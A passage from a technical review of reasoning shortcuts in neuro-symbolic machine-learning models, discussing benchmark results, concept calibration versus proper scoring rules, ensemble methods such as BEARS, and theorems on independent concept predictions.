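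On BDD-OIA, the concept score of 0.39 should be compared with 0.60 rather than 1, because even an extractor trained directly on the concept annotations reached only 0.60. This was partly because some annotations were poor. For many left turns, for example, the concepts that would justify the turn were marked as absent. The gap of about 0.2 is still large. On the training images, DeepProbLog mapped all the true combinations of concepts behind some labels to a single learned combination.

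The model with the better concepts had the lower label score, 0.65 against 0.71. A developer who chose between the two by label performance would have picked the one with the worse concepts. Researchers in the field usually choose their training settings by label performance, as Marconato and colleagues did for MNIST-EvenOdd.

### The rsbench benchmark suite

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a public suite of tasks of this kind covering arithmetic, logic and driving. Each task comes with its rule in a standard logical format, and most have a generator that lets researchers control which concept combinations appear in the training data.

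The suite also includes countrss, a program that counts the solutions to a task before anyone trains a model. For the logical AND of three bits, with every combination in the data, it finds six, one for each order in which a model can arrange the bits. For XOR it finds 24, because with each order a model can also invert any two bits or none. Both totals include the intended solution. With only one training example, the XOR total rises to 192. The earlier count of 65,536 for XOR was higher because it let each learned bit depend on all three true bits.

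Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three tasks, with ten runs each:

- **Digits:** MNIST-EvenOdd, as described above.
- **Kandinsky patterns:** Each input consists of several small pictures with three colored shapes. The label says whether the pictures follow the same pattern, such as "all colors differ" or "exactly two shapes are the same".
- **Driving:** SDD-OIA has the same concepts and rules as BDD-OIA but uses computer-generated street scenes.

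The table gives the label F1 first and the concept F1 second.

| Model | Digits | Kandinsky patterns | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

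The concepts are so poor on Kandinsky because the rule depends only on which colors are the same and which shapes are the same. A model can therefore rename the three colors in any of 6 ways and the three shapes in any of 6 ways. It can also report colors as shapes and shapes as colors, because the rule treats them alike. That makes 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 ways to name everything that are consistent with the rule, and only one is correct. One chosen at random would name about a third of the attributes correctly, which is close to the concept scores of the models without concept annotations.

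Not every low concept score in the table is evidence of a shortcut. Logic Tensor Networks had a label F1 of only 0.66 on the digits, so those models had not fit the labels well. The last two models have no named concepts, so the researchers looked for concepts in the models' internal activations with a method called TCAV, which can add noise. The concept bottleneck models had a few annotations to learn from. On the digit task these covered only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9, and the concept F1 of 0.44 is about what a model would get by learning just those four.

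DeepProbLog shows the clearest shortcut on the digit task. It predicted the labels well but got almost no concepts right, and it used only about half of the ten available digits. On the driving task, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the models under the emergency rule for ambulances. Label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks.

### Newer results on the same tasks

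*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, October 2026) reports new results on several of these tasks. One of its baselines is a semantic probabilistic layer, which is closely related to DeepProbLog. The table compares this baseline's average results over ten runs with those of a model that also trained on every concept annotation.

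| Task | Label accuracy, labels only | Concept F1, labels only | Concept F1, with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 98.5% | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| MNIST-Half | 100% | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Three-bit logical rule | 100% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 76.6% | 0.28 | 0.46 |

On BDD-OIA, Song and Hoehndorf merged the original concepts into six, such as "pedestrian present" and "clear path", and the label was either stop or go. Concept annotations raised the concept F1 from 0.28 to 0.46 but the label accuracy only from 76.6% to 77.0%. As in 2023, the concept F1 stayed low even with annotations, so missing annotations were not the only problem. The extractor worked from fixed image features, which may not have contained enough information about all six concepts.

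### Architecture and the training signal

The result for digit addition looks surprising because earlier work found that models can learn addition with nearly perfect concepts. Xu found the same in August 2026. The results differ because the extractors received different input. Song and Hoehndorf attribute much of the error to models that swap the two digits. In Xu's main experiment, one network read each image separately, so it could not learn to swap them.

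Xu trained ten models on addition and ten on multiplication, each with 6,000 random digit pairs. The test set had 2,000 pairs, 20 of each combination, so the ten addition models made 20,000 predictions in total. They read both digits correctly in 96.8% of these and never reached the right sum from the wrong digits.

The 94 cases mentioned earlier, all with a product of 0, came from the multiplication models' 20,000 predictions. The training signal helps explain why they occurred there. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second digits are 0, the model's probability for a product of 0 is

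1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Once p₁ is 0.99, this probability is at least 0.99 however the network classifies the second digit, so training does almost nothing to correct a mistake in that digit. In 66 of the 94 cases, the network recognized the 0 but mistook the other digit for a different nonzero one. In another 26, it read both digits as 0.

These misreadings were isolated, so they are not shortcuts in the sense used so far. Still, they show how selective training can be. Across the two tasks, 49 labels had more than one possible digit pair, and the errors occurred at only one of those labels.

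Xu then gave each digit position its own network. This allows more kinds of error, but training rarely produced the new kinds, so the results changed little. The multiplication models made 101 such mistakes, again only at 0, and the addition models made one, reading 2 and 7 as 7 and 2.

The outcome was very different in a second experiment, where models had to decide whether two objects matched in color, shape and material, using random vectors with added noise instead of images. In about two thirds of the 30,000 test predictions on matching objects, the model gave the right label with wrong attributes. Xu set the noise high to produce many such errors, so this fraction is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary training.

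### Chance and the pull towards certainty

When several solutions fit the labels equally well, the random starting weights can determine which one the network learns. In two-bit XOR, the correct and inverted readings differ only in which of the network's two outputs stands for 0. Those outputs start with random weights from the same distribution, so each reading is equally likely. This is consistent with the 11 inversions in 20 runs.

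The same symmetry argument applies to the Kandinsky patterns. If the outputs for colors and shapes have the same structure and start from the same distribution, a run that learns one of the 72 consistent namings has a 1 in 72 chance of learning the correct one. On the three-bit rule in the October 2026 results, every run predicted the labels almost perfectly, but concept F1 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

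On MNIST-EvenOdd, however, the models learned the wrong digits almost every time, although the correct digits fit the sums just as well.

Many models also have a bias towards certainty. Song and Hoehndorf cite earlier work by van Krieken and colleagues showing that, when a model treats its concepts as independent, the best solutions tend to be ones that are certain of every concept. XOR shows how this works. Let p₁ and p₂ now be the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1. The probability that the bits differ is

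p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂

Suppose the correct label is "different" and the extractor starts with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, which gives the label a probability of 0.52. Raising p₁ or lowering p₂ increases that probability, so training pushes the extractor towards certainty about (1, 0). If the starting values are swapped, the label's probability is still 0.52, but training pushes towards (0, 1). The extractor cannot fit the label by staying at p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, which gives the label a probability of only 0.5. A small initial difference therefore becomes full confidence in one of the two readings. Ensembles and diffusion models can avoid this by representing both readings.

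Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that neuro-symbolic models also often collapse concepts, merging them into a few combinations, as DeepProbLog did on the digit and driving tasks.

### Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

In the rsbench experiments, pretrained CLIP features improved the labels more than the concepts, even though a network that has learned from millions of images might be expected to separate pedestrians from red lights before it sees any driving labels. On the Kandinsky patterns, the label F1 was 0.72 for an ordinary network and 0.99 with CLIP features, while the concept F1 stayed at about a third. This is only weak evidence that the features did not help with the concepts, because TCAV may have missed some of them.

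A pretrained model can also supply the concept annotations. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared annotations from three vision-language models with the datasets' own. The table gives precision (the share of a concept's detections that are right), followed by recall (the share of its true occurrences that the model finds).

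| Annotator | Synthetic 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Quality varied greatly between datasets. All three models did worst on the simplest images, plain geometric shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on few synthetic images of this kind, since the models had surely learned the colors and shapes themselves.

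The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models on such annotations. They evaluated the concepts by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Source of concept annotations | Label F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
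| Faces | Dataset | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On the faces, where the label was the person's gender, the model with CLIP annotations predicted labels better than the one with human annotations, even though its concepts were much worse. The AUC values below 0.5 are worse than random, so some concepts may have been reversed rather than uninformative.

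These concepts were wrong mainly because their annotations were wrong, so the cause also differs from that of an ordinary reasoning shortcut. The learned label map compensated for the errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues saw the same pattern with CLIP and Grounding DINO on their synthetic images.

All three annotators are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might annotate better, but didn't test any because of the cost. Their results show that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good concepts, but they don't show how well current models would do.

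There is even less evidence on language models. The closest case is LLaVA-Phi3, which combines a small language model with an image encoder, but Debole and colleagues tested it only as an annotator. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues list foundation and language models among the field's extensions and open problems. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for purely neural models, because these contain no explicit rule that connects concepts to labels. To test a language model, researchers would first have to establish which internal concepts it uses and how its answers depend on them.

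### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can argue that shortcut counts greatly overstate the problem. Digit addition has an enormous number of possible shortcuts, but having the network read one image at a time removed every shortcut in the 2023 experiments. Many of the counted shortcuts would also require a network to treat similar images in arbitrary ways.

The choice of benchmarks adds to this impression. Bortolotti and colleagues selected tasks that provably have shortcuts, and MNIST-EvenOdd guarantees shortcuts by leaving out 84 of the 100 digit pairs. A concept F1 of 0.06 on such a task shows how badly training can go, but not how often it goes badly on other tasks.

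These objections apply less to BDD-OIA, a 2020 dataset built to study driving decisions and their explanations, not reasoning shortcuts. Models trained only on its labels still learned much worse concepts than models trained with concept annotations. The XOR and coin experiments also show that models readily learn some shortcuts, especially those that only swap the names of concepts.

Marconato and colleagues take a middle position in their overview, writing that shortcuts can occur whenever the rule is too loose but don't have to, and that it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications. BDD-OIA is the only rsbench task with photographs of real scenes.

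## Would measuring calibration on the concepts reveal the fault?

Measuring calibration on the concepts would reveal some faults. If annotators record the true concepts for a few hundred test images, a developer can compute the ECE on the concepts as well as on the labels. This exposes an extractor that is confidently wrong, but it can miss one whose probabilities match how often the concepts occur, even if that extractor has learned nothing about the concepts beyond what the label implies.

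### Confident mistakes

Suppose 40% of dashcam images show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 15% show only a pedestrian, 30% show only a red light and 15% show both. The faulty extractor from the driving example switches on its red-light concept whenever an image shows a pedestrian, a red light or both, and it never switches on its pedestrian concept.

It gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0 in every image, but 30% of the images contain one, so the ECE for that concept is 30%. It gives "red light" a probability of 1 in 60% of the images, but only 75% of those images contain one. The ECE for that concept is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 = 15%.

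These figures are also the extractor's error rates, because an extractor that gives every concept value a probability of 0 or 1 has a concept ECE equal to the share of values it gets wrong. The XOR extractor that inverts both bits gets every value wrong, so its concept ECE is 100%. Measuring concept calibration therefore detects every deterministic shortcut, provided the test images include the scenes that the extractor misclassifies.

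*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes concept calibration as a goal for models with shortcuts. It compares two models that confuse pedestrians with red lights. One is certain that a pedestrian is a red light, while the other gives each possibility a probability of 50%. The paper describes the second model as "just as confused" but calibrated. That model still can't tell a pedestrian from a red light, but its uncertainty warns users not to trust those two concepts.

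### A calibrated extractor that has learned only the label

An extreme version of the second model is an extractor that works out an image's correct label y and then outputs how common each concept combination is among images with that label:

p(c | x) = share of the images labeled y that show combination c

With the frequencies above, its outputs are:

| Correct label | Neither | Pedestrian only | Red light only | Both | Any pedestrian | Any red light |
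|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If each combination has one certain label, this extractor is perfectly calibrated on the concepts:

1. Sort the images by the extractor's output. Images with the same label get the same output, and images with different labels get different ones, because no combination has two labels. Each group therefore contains exactly the images with one label.
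2. Within a group, the extractor gives each combination a probability equal to its share of that group.
3. The stated probability therefore matches the observed frequency for every combination in every group.

The same holds for single concepts. The extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 in every image labeled "stop", and half of those images contain a pedestrian. If the extractor gave a concept the same probability under two labels, the concept would be equally frequent in both groups of images, so combining the groups would not create a gap between probability and frequency.

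The extractor also puts all its probability on combinations with the correct label, so the model predicts every label correctly. The extractor is one of the mixtures of shortcuts described earlier, and it gives the same output for a lone pedestrian as for a lone red light.

Statisticians know the general principle behind this proof. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), a forecast is calibrated whenever it equals the true distribution of the outcome given some body of information, however limited. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) gives the converse, that a calibrated forecast is the best one possible given only the information in the forecast itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) makes the same point about groups, that a forecaster can divide the inputs in any way and be calibrated by reporting the outcome frequencies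 within each group.

The table compares three ways of grouping the driving images, with a Brier score (average squared error) for each concept.

| Grouping | Concept ECE | Brier score, pedestrian | Brier score, red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| all images together | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| by label | 0 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| by true combination | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last extractor has learned the concepts, but the ECE is 0 in every row.

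Calibration requires the right frequencies. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf argue that when the labels leave concepts undetermined, the ideal output gives each member of the confusion set equal probability. In the driving example, this would give both "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 2/3 in every image labeled "stop". The true frequencies are 1/2 and 3/4, so the ECE would be 10% for pedestrians and 5% for red lights. An even split is perfectly calibrated only if the combinations in the set are equally common.

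### Calibration and refinement

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a standard decomposition that explains why the Brier score separates these extractors when calibration does not:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

Computing the two parts starts with grouping all cases by their stated probability. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes within the groups, which is q(1 − q) for a group where a share q of the cases turn out true. Lower is better for both.

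Suppose an extractor gives a concept a probability of 0.7 for each image in a group, but only 40% of the images show it. The calibration score is (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the refinement score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Their sum, 0.33, equals the Brier score calculated directly, 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7².

Now take a bit that is 1 in half of the images, and three extractors:

| Extractor | Probability of 1 when the bit is 1 | Probability of 1 when the bit is 0 | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
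|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inverted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correct extractor gets the same calibration score as the one that ignores the image, and the same refinement score as the inverted one, which also separates the 0s from the 1s perfectly. The full score is the only one of the three on which no other extractor does as well as the correct one.

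The worse of two extractors can even have the better calibration score. An extractor that gives the true value of the bit a probability of 75% in every image always ranks the correct value first, and its refinement score is 0. But its calibration score, 0.0625, is worse than that of the extractor that always outputs 50%.

Foster and Hart conclude that forecasters should be judged by the Brier score, not by calibration alone. The same reasoning applies to concepts, so a developer who has concept labels should compute a full proper score on them, such as the Brier score or log loss.

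Reporting accuracy next to ECE catches all three cases in the table. However, *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that the two together cannot detect a model that gives every prediction the same confidence, and recommends always reporting proper scores as well.

A Brier score should be compared with a baseline. If only 2% of images contain a pedestrian, an extractor that always outputs 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent. It is more useful to measure how much an extractor improves on that constant prediction, and here the improvement is zero.

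Ambiguous images create the opposite problem, because even the best extractor scores above zero on them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides refinement into information that the model discarded and uncertainty that remains even with the full input. In the paper's example, an outcome has a probability of 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the rest, and a model always predicts 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 for discarded information and 0.09 for remaining uncertainty. A better model could remove only the 0.16. When the true probabilities are unknown, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest estimating the two parts with a powerful reference model.

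### What trained networks did on XOR

In their XOR experiment with handwritten 0s and 1s, van Krieken and colleagues also measured accuracy and calibration on the concepts. They compared three architectures:

- **Independent:** one network reads each digit separately.
- **Joint:** the model looks at both images and outputs a probability for each of the four digit pairs.
- **Autoregressive:** the model reads the left digit first, then uses the result when it reads the right one.

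They trained each architecture with two losses. The label loss rewards only the correct label. The uniform loss also rewards giving equal probability to every digit pair that fits the label. They trained each combination 20 times, and the table gives averages in percent, with standard deviations for the concept scores.

| Architecture | Loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
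| Independent | label | 99.8 | 45.0 ± 51.0 | 55.0 ± 49.6 |
| Independent | uniform | 51.5 | 46.3 ± 0.0 | 28.7 ± 0.0 |
| Joint | label | 99.7 | 53.6 ± 15.0 | 45.0 ± 15.5 |
| Joint | uniform | 99.7 | 45.6 ± 7.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 |
| Autoregressive | label | 99.9 | 45.0 ± 51.0 | 55.0 ± 49.7 |
| Autoregressive | uniform | 99.9 | 51.0 ± 12.6 | 10.2 ± 7.1 |

The averages in the first row combine two opposite results. In 11 of the 20 runs, the independent model inverted the digits, so its concept accuracy was close to 0% and its concept ECE close to 100%. In the other nine, it learned the correct digits, so its accuracy was close to 100% and its ECE close to 0%. This split gives an average accuracy of 45% and an average ECE of 55%, each with a standard deviation of 51 points. Concept calibration works well as a test for these models, because the ECE of a single run shows whether the model inverted the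 digits.

The joint model with the uniform loss had almost the same average concept accuracy, 45.6%, but an ECE of only 6.6%. When the digits differed, it gave (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of about 50% each. Each digit therefore had about a 50% probability of being a 1, and small fluctuations determined which value was more likely. The model is very close to the extractor in the proof. It predicts 99.7% of the labels correctly and has a low concept ECE, but it can't tell a 0 from a 1.

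The independent model with the uniform loss failed even on the labels. Because it cannot represent an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0), its loss is lowest when it gives each digit a 50% chance of being a 1 in every image. Constant outputs of 50% should give an ECE of about 4% on this test set, so the reported ECE of 28.7% is hard to explain.

### The traffic-light task

The second task, Traffic Lights MNIST, uses the same digits but labels a pair 0 only if both digits are 1s. This removes the shortcut for a network that reads each digit separately. Such a network must read a 1 as a 1 to label pairs of 1s correctly, and it must then read a 0 as a 0 to label mixed pairs correctly.

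| Architecture | Loss | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | label | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| Independent | uniform | 70.6 | 46.3 | 30.2 |
| Joint | label | 99.9 | 69.3 | 29.7 |
| Joint | uniform | 99.9 | 75.7 | 0.8 |
| Autoregressive | label | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| Autoregressive | uniform | 99.8 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

With the label loss, the independent and autoregressive models learned the digits almost perfectly. The joint model did not, because the task still has shortcuts for an extractor that processes both images together. As in the driving rule, three of the four combinations share a label.

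With the uniform loss, the joint model's scores almost exactly match those of an extractor that has learned only the label. Judging by the scores of the models that gave every pair the same answer, about 29.4% of the test pairs are two 1s, and about 46.3% of all digits are 0s. The label-only extractor identifies the pairs of 1s with certainty. For every other pair, it gives each of the three possible combinations a probability of 1/3, so it gives each digit a 2/3 chance of being a 0 and reads all of these digits as 0s.

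Its concept accuracy would be 29.4% + 46.3% = 75.7%, the same as the joint model's. About 65.6% of the digits it classifies as 0s are 0s, compared with the 66.7% probability it assigns. These make up 70.6% of all digits, so its ECE would be about 0.7%, compared with 0.8% for the joint model.

The autoregressive model, the other uniform-loss model in the last rows, read 88.8% of the digits correctly, 13 percentage points more than this one. But its concept ECE was higher, at 15.0%, so a developer who chose between the two by concept ECE would pick the less accurate model. The autoregressive model's ECE was probably high because the uniform loss made it underconfident even on digits it could distinguish.

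### When new names are enough

The inverted extractor has a refinement score of 0, which suggests that it is easy to repair. Foster and Hart show that the refinement score is the lowest Brier score achievable by replacing each stated probability with a different one. For the inverted extractor, swapping 0 and 1 reduces the Brier score from 1 to 0. If the extractor is consistent, a single labeled digit is enough to show that the swap is needed.

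More generally, a developer can repair any one-to-one coding of a concept's values by finding out which output stands for which value. For ten digits, the developer needs one labeled example of each of nine digits and can identify the last by elimination. If the extractor sometimes misreads digits, the developer needs a few more examples of each.

Common recalibration methods would not make this repair. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain, developers often allow only adjustments that preserve the ranking of the predictions, so an image that scored higher than another never ends up scoring lower than it. For the inverted extractor, the best adjustment of this kind is to output 50% for every image. This makes the extractor perfectly calibrated, reducing its calibration score from 1 to 0, but raises its refinement score from 0 to 0.25 because the outputs no longer contain the information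 needed for the repair.

Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that, for models with several concepts, matching learned concepts to true ones after training works only if the model has learned one of the harmless recodings described earlier, which reorder the concepts or rename their values. Suppose a model with 21 yes-or-no concepts has learned such a recoding. If the true concepts are independent and each is present in half of the images, about 15 fully labeled images would usually be enough to match them all, because each image rules out about half of the remaining wrong matches.

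If the extractor has instead scrambled the concepts together, as in the talkative driving example, the code may still be one-to-one. But a developer would then have to decode whole combinations of concepts, and 21 concepts have about 2.1 million combinations.

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, study how many labels the matching takes when the learned values are continuous and the labels are noisy. Their theory assumes that the model has already separated the underlying variables. For their linear method, the number of labels that is enough grows with

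(p + √(8p × L) + 8L) ÷ E², where L = ln(d/δ)

Here d is the number of concepts, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, p is the number of features used to describe each learned variable, and E is the required precision. Because d appears only inside the logarithm, increasing the number of concepts from 10 to 1,000 less than doubles the requirement when p = 1 and δ = 0.05.

They also tested the method on representations from several existing models, which didn't always separate the variables perfectly. The table shows the share of concepts that the method matched to the wrong variable, averaged over 50 runs.

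| Data | Model | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic time series | DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic time series | iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Rendered 3D objects | CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Rendered 3D objects | iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

A correctly matched concept can still be inaccurate. On the 3D objects, the linear method matched every concept correctly with 1,000 labels, but its predictions explained less than half of the variation in the true values. More labels barely increased that share.

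### Why merged concepts stay merged

Renaming cannot separate values that the extractor f has merged. If f gives the same output for a 4 and a 6, any renaming r also gives them the same result, because f(x) = f(x′) implies r(f(x)) = r(f(x′)).

In the parity task, one extractor reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. If all ten digits are equally common, the best a developer can do with its output is to give each even digit a probability of 20% when it outputs 0, and each odd digit 20% when it outputs 1. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they identify the digit correctly only 20% of the time.

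The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a score for this fault, called concept collapse. For a set of true concept combinations that all occur in the data, it is the share of possible outputs that the extractor never uses. On single digits, the score is 80% for the parity reader, which uses two of ten values, and 0% for an extractor that inverts bits. It misses the inversion but detects merging, which renaming can't repair. DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digits on MNIST-EvenOdd, so renaming its concepts could not have recovered the other digits.

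A few concept labels can also improve the concepts if the developer retrains the extractor with them. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) create a prototype for each concept value by averaging the network's internal representations of the images labeled with that value. The model then classifies new images by their distance from the prototypes, while training continues to enforce the rule that connects concepts to labels. With one labeled example per concept value, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on the Kandinsky patterns. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labeled image per digit to choose among the readings that fit a label.

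Unlike renaming, this changes what the extractor learns, so it can prevent values from merging. It works only if images showing the same concept value cluster together in the network's internal representation. Such clustering is plausible for handwritten digits but harder to achieve in street scenes, and the overview lists BDD-OIA as a task on which prototypes did not prevent all shortcuts.

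## Can a model report which of its concepts are undetermined?

The repairs described so far all need concept labels. Even without them, a model might be uncertain about exactly the concepts that the training labels leave undetermined, and confident about the rest. Researchers call this shortcut awareness. For a lone pedestrian, an aware driving model spreads its belief over the whole confusion set ("pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both"). It still predicts "stop" with certainty, because all three lead to that label. For an empty road, the confusion set has one member, so the model is certain of the concepts too.

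A model's awareness of which concepts are undetermined helps users see which ones not to rely on and helps engineers decide which ones to annotate, but it doesn't improve the concepts themselves.

### An ensemble whose members disagree

The approach began in 2024 with BEARS, a method by Marconato and colleagues. They set three requirements for an aware model:

- It should be accurate and confident about concepts that no shortcut affects, and have low confidence in the others. They call this calibration.
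- It should still predict the labels accurately.
- It should not need expensive concept annotations.

Among the many extractors that predict the labels as well as possible, Marconato and colleagues look for the one with the highest entropy H(C | G), which measures how uncertain the learned concepts C are given the true concepts G. For a lone pedestrian, the entropy is 0 if the extractor is certain of one combination, 1 bit if it splits probability evenly between two, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if it splits evenly among all three. Higher entropy would require putting some probability on "neither", which would make the label less certain.

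Training can't maximize this entropy directly, because nobody has recorded the true concepts. But as shown earlier, every extractor that fits deterministic labels perfectly is a mixture of deterministic extractors. Averaging several confident extractors that disagree can therefore produce the same uncertainty. In the paper's example, one extractor classifies both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, and another classifies both as pedestrians. Each is overconfident, but their average gives the two concepts equal probability.

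BEARS builds such an ensemble one member at a time. Each new extractor maximizes

label log-likelihood + γ₁ × KL(new member ‖ ensemble average) + γ₂ × entropy of the new member

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards concepts that differ from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new member. The developer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Reaching the maximum entropy could theoretically take as many members as there are deterministic solutions, but Marconato and colleagues found that 5 to 10 were enough for a large improvement. Training time grows with each added member.

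On MNIST-Half, the digit task with only four training sums, they compared BEARS with standard ways of reducing overconfidence. The table gives the ECE in percent for DeepProbLog, first on the kinds of sums in the training data and then on all others.

| Method | Labels | Concepts | Labels, new sums | Concepts, new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 2 | 69 | 92 | 87 |
| with dropout | 2 | 69 | 91 | 86 |
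| with Laplace approximation | 6 | 65 | 87 | 82 |
| with ordinary ensemble | 1 | 64 | 83 | 77 |
| with BEARS | 9 | 37 | 39 | 38 |

DeepProbLog's label predictions were almost perfectly calibrated on familiar sums, but its concept predictions were badly overconfident. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, and the Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty around one trained network, barely reduced this overconfidence. Both mostly produce variations on a single solution, and a different reading of the digits may require a very different network.

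BEARS roughly halved the concept ECE, at the expense of slightly worse label calibration on familiar sums. It didn't reduce label accuracy, which van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) measured in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* at 99.2% with BEARS and 98.2% without. Concept accuracy was 43.3% with BEARS and 42.8% without, so the concept predictions were wrong about as often as before, but less confident.

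The ensemble was confident about the digit 0 and uncertain about 1, 2, 3 and 4. Marconato and colleagues consider this correct because, in their analysis, only 0 is determined. But if one network classifies each image separately, the sum 0 + 1 also determines 1, as shown earlier, so the uncertainty about 1 is unnecessary.

In their last experiment, on the Kandinsky patterns, they started with ten labeled red squares and then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 requests. Ordinary DeepProbLog leveled off at around 75%, no better than choosing objects at random, because it assigned high confidence to its mistakes.

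### Why independent predictions get in the way

Most neuro-symbolic models predict each concept separately and multiply the probabilities, which makes the label quick to compute. In XOR, this makes awareness impossible because such a model can't represent an even split between (0, 1) and (1, 0). If it gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1, each of the four pairs gets a probability of 25%, and the model predicts the label no better than chance.

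van Krieken and colleagues prove two general results about this in their 2025 paper on the independence assumption. They assume that each image shows one true combination and that each combination has one label. They then take a set of readings that all fit the labels and ask whether an independent model can mix them. The confusion set of a true combination here contains whatever those readings turn it into.

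Theorem 7 covers models that can represent at least one mixture in which every reading has some weight. A model can do this only if the concepts that vary within each confusion set take every possible combination of values. In XOR, both bits vary in the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)}, so the set would have to contain all four pairs.

The driving rule also fails the condition. With yes-or-no concepts, the number of members in a set of this form must be a power of two, but "stop" has three combinations. Spreading probability evenly over those three gives each concept a probability of 2/3. An independent model with the same concept probabilities would assign 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to "neither", so it would predict "go" with a probability of 11% when a pedestrian is in the road. It could keep the label certain by assigning a probability of 1 to a red light and leaving only the pedestrian uncertain, but then it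 would wrongly predict a red light whenever there is only a pedestrian.

A task that does satisfy the condition has two bits and a label equal to the first, so the labels give no information about the second. An independent model can assign 100% probability to the correct value of the first bit and 50% to each value of the second, and still predict the labels correctly. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are of little practical use, because the task doesn't use the second concept.

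Theorem 8 concerns models that can represent every possible mixture of the readings. An independent model can do this if and only if each confusion set has either one member or two members that differ in a single concept. If we add a third bit that doesn't affect the label to the example, an independent model can still give both irrelevant bits a probability of 50%, but it can't represent a mixture in which those two bits are always equal.

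The theorems assume that the image determines the concepts. If a truck blocks part of the view, the concepts may depend on each other even under the best possible beliefs, and a model that treats concepts as independent can't represent those beliefs either.

### The dispute over independence

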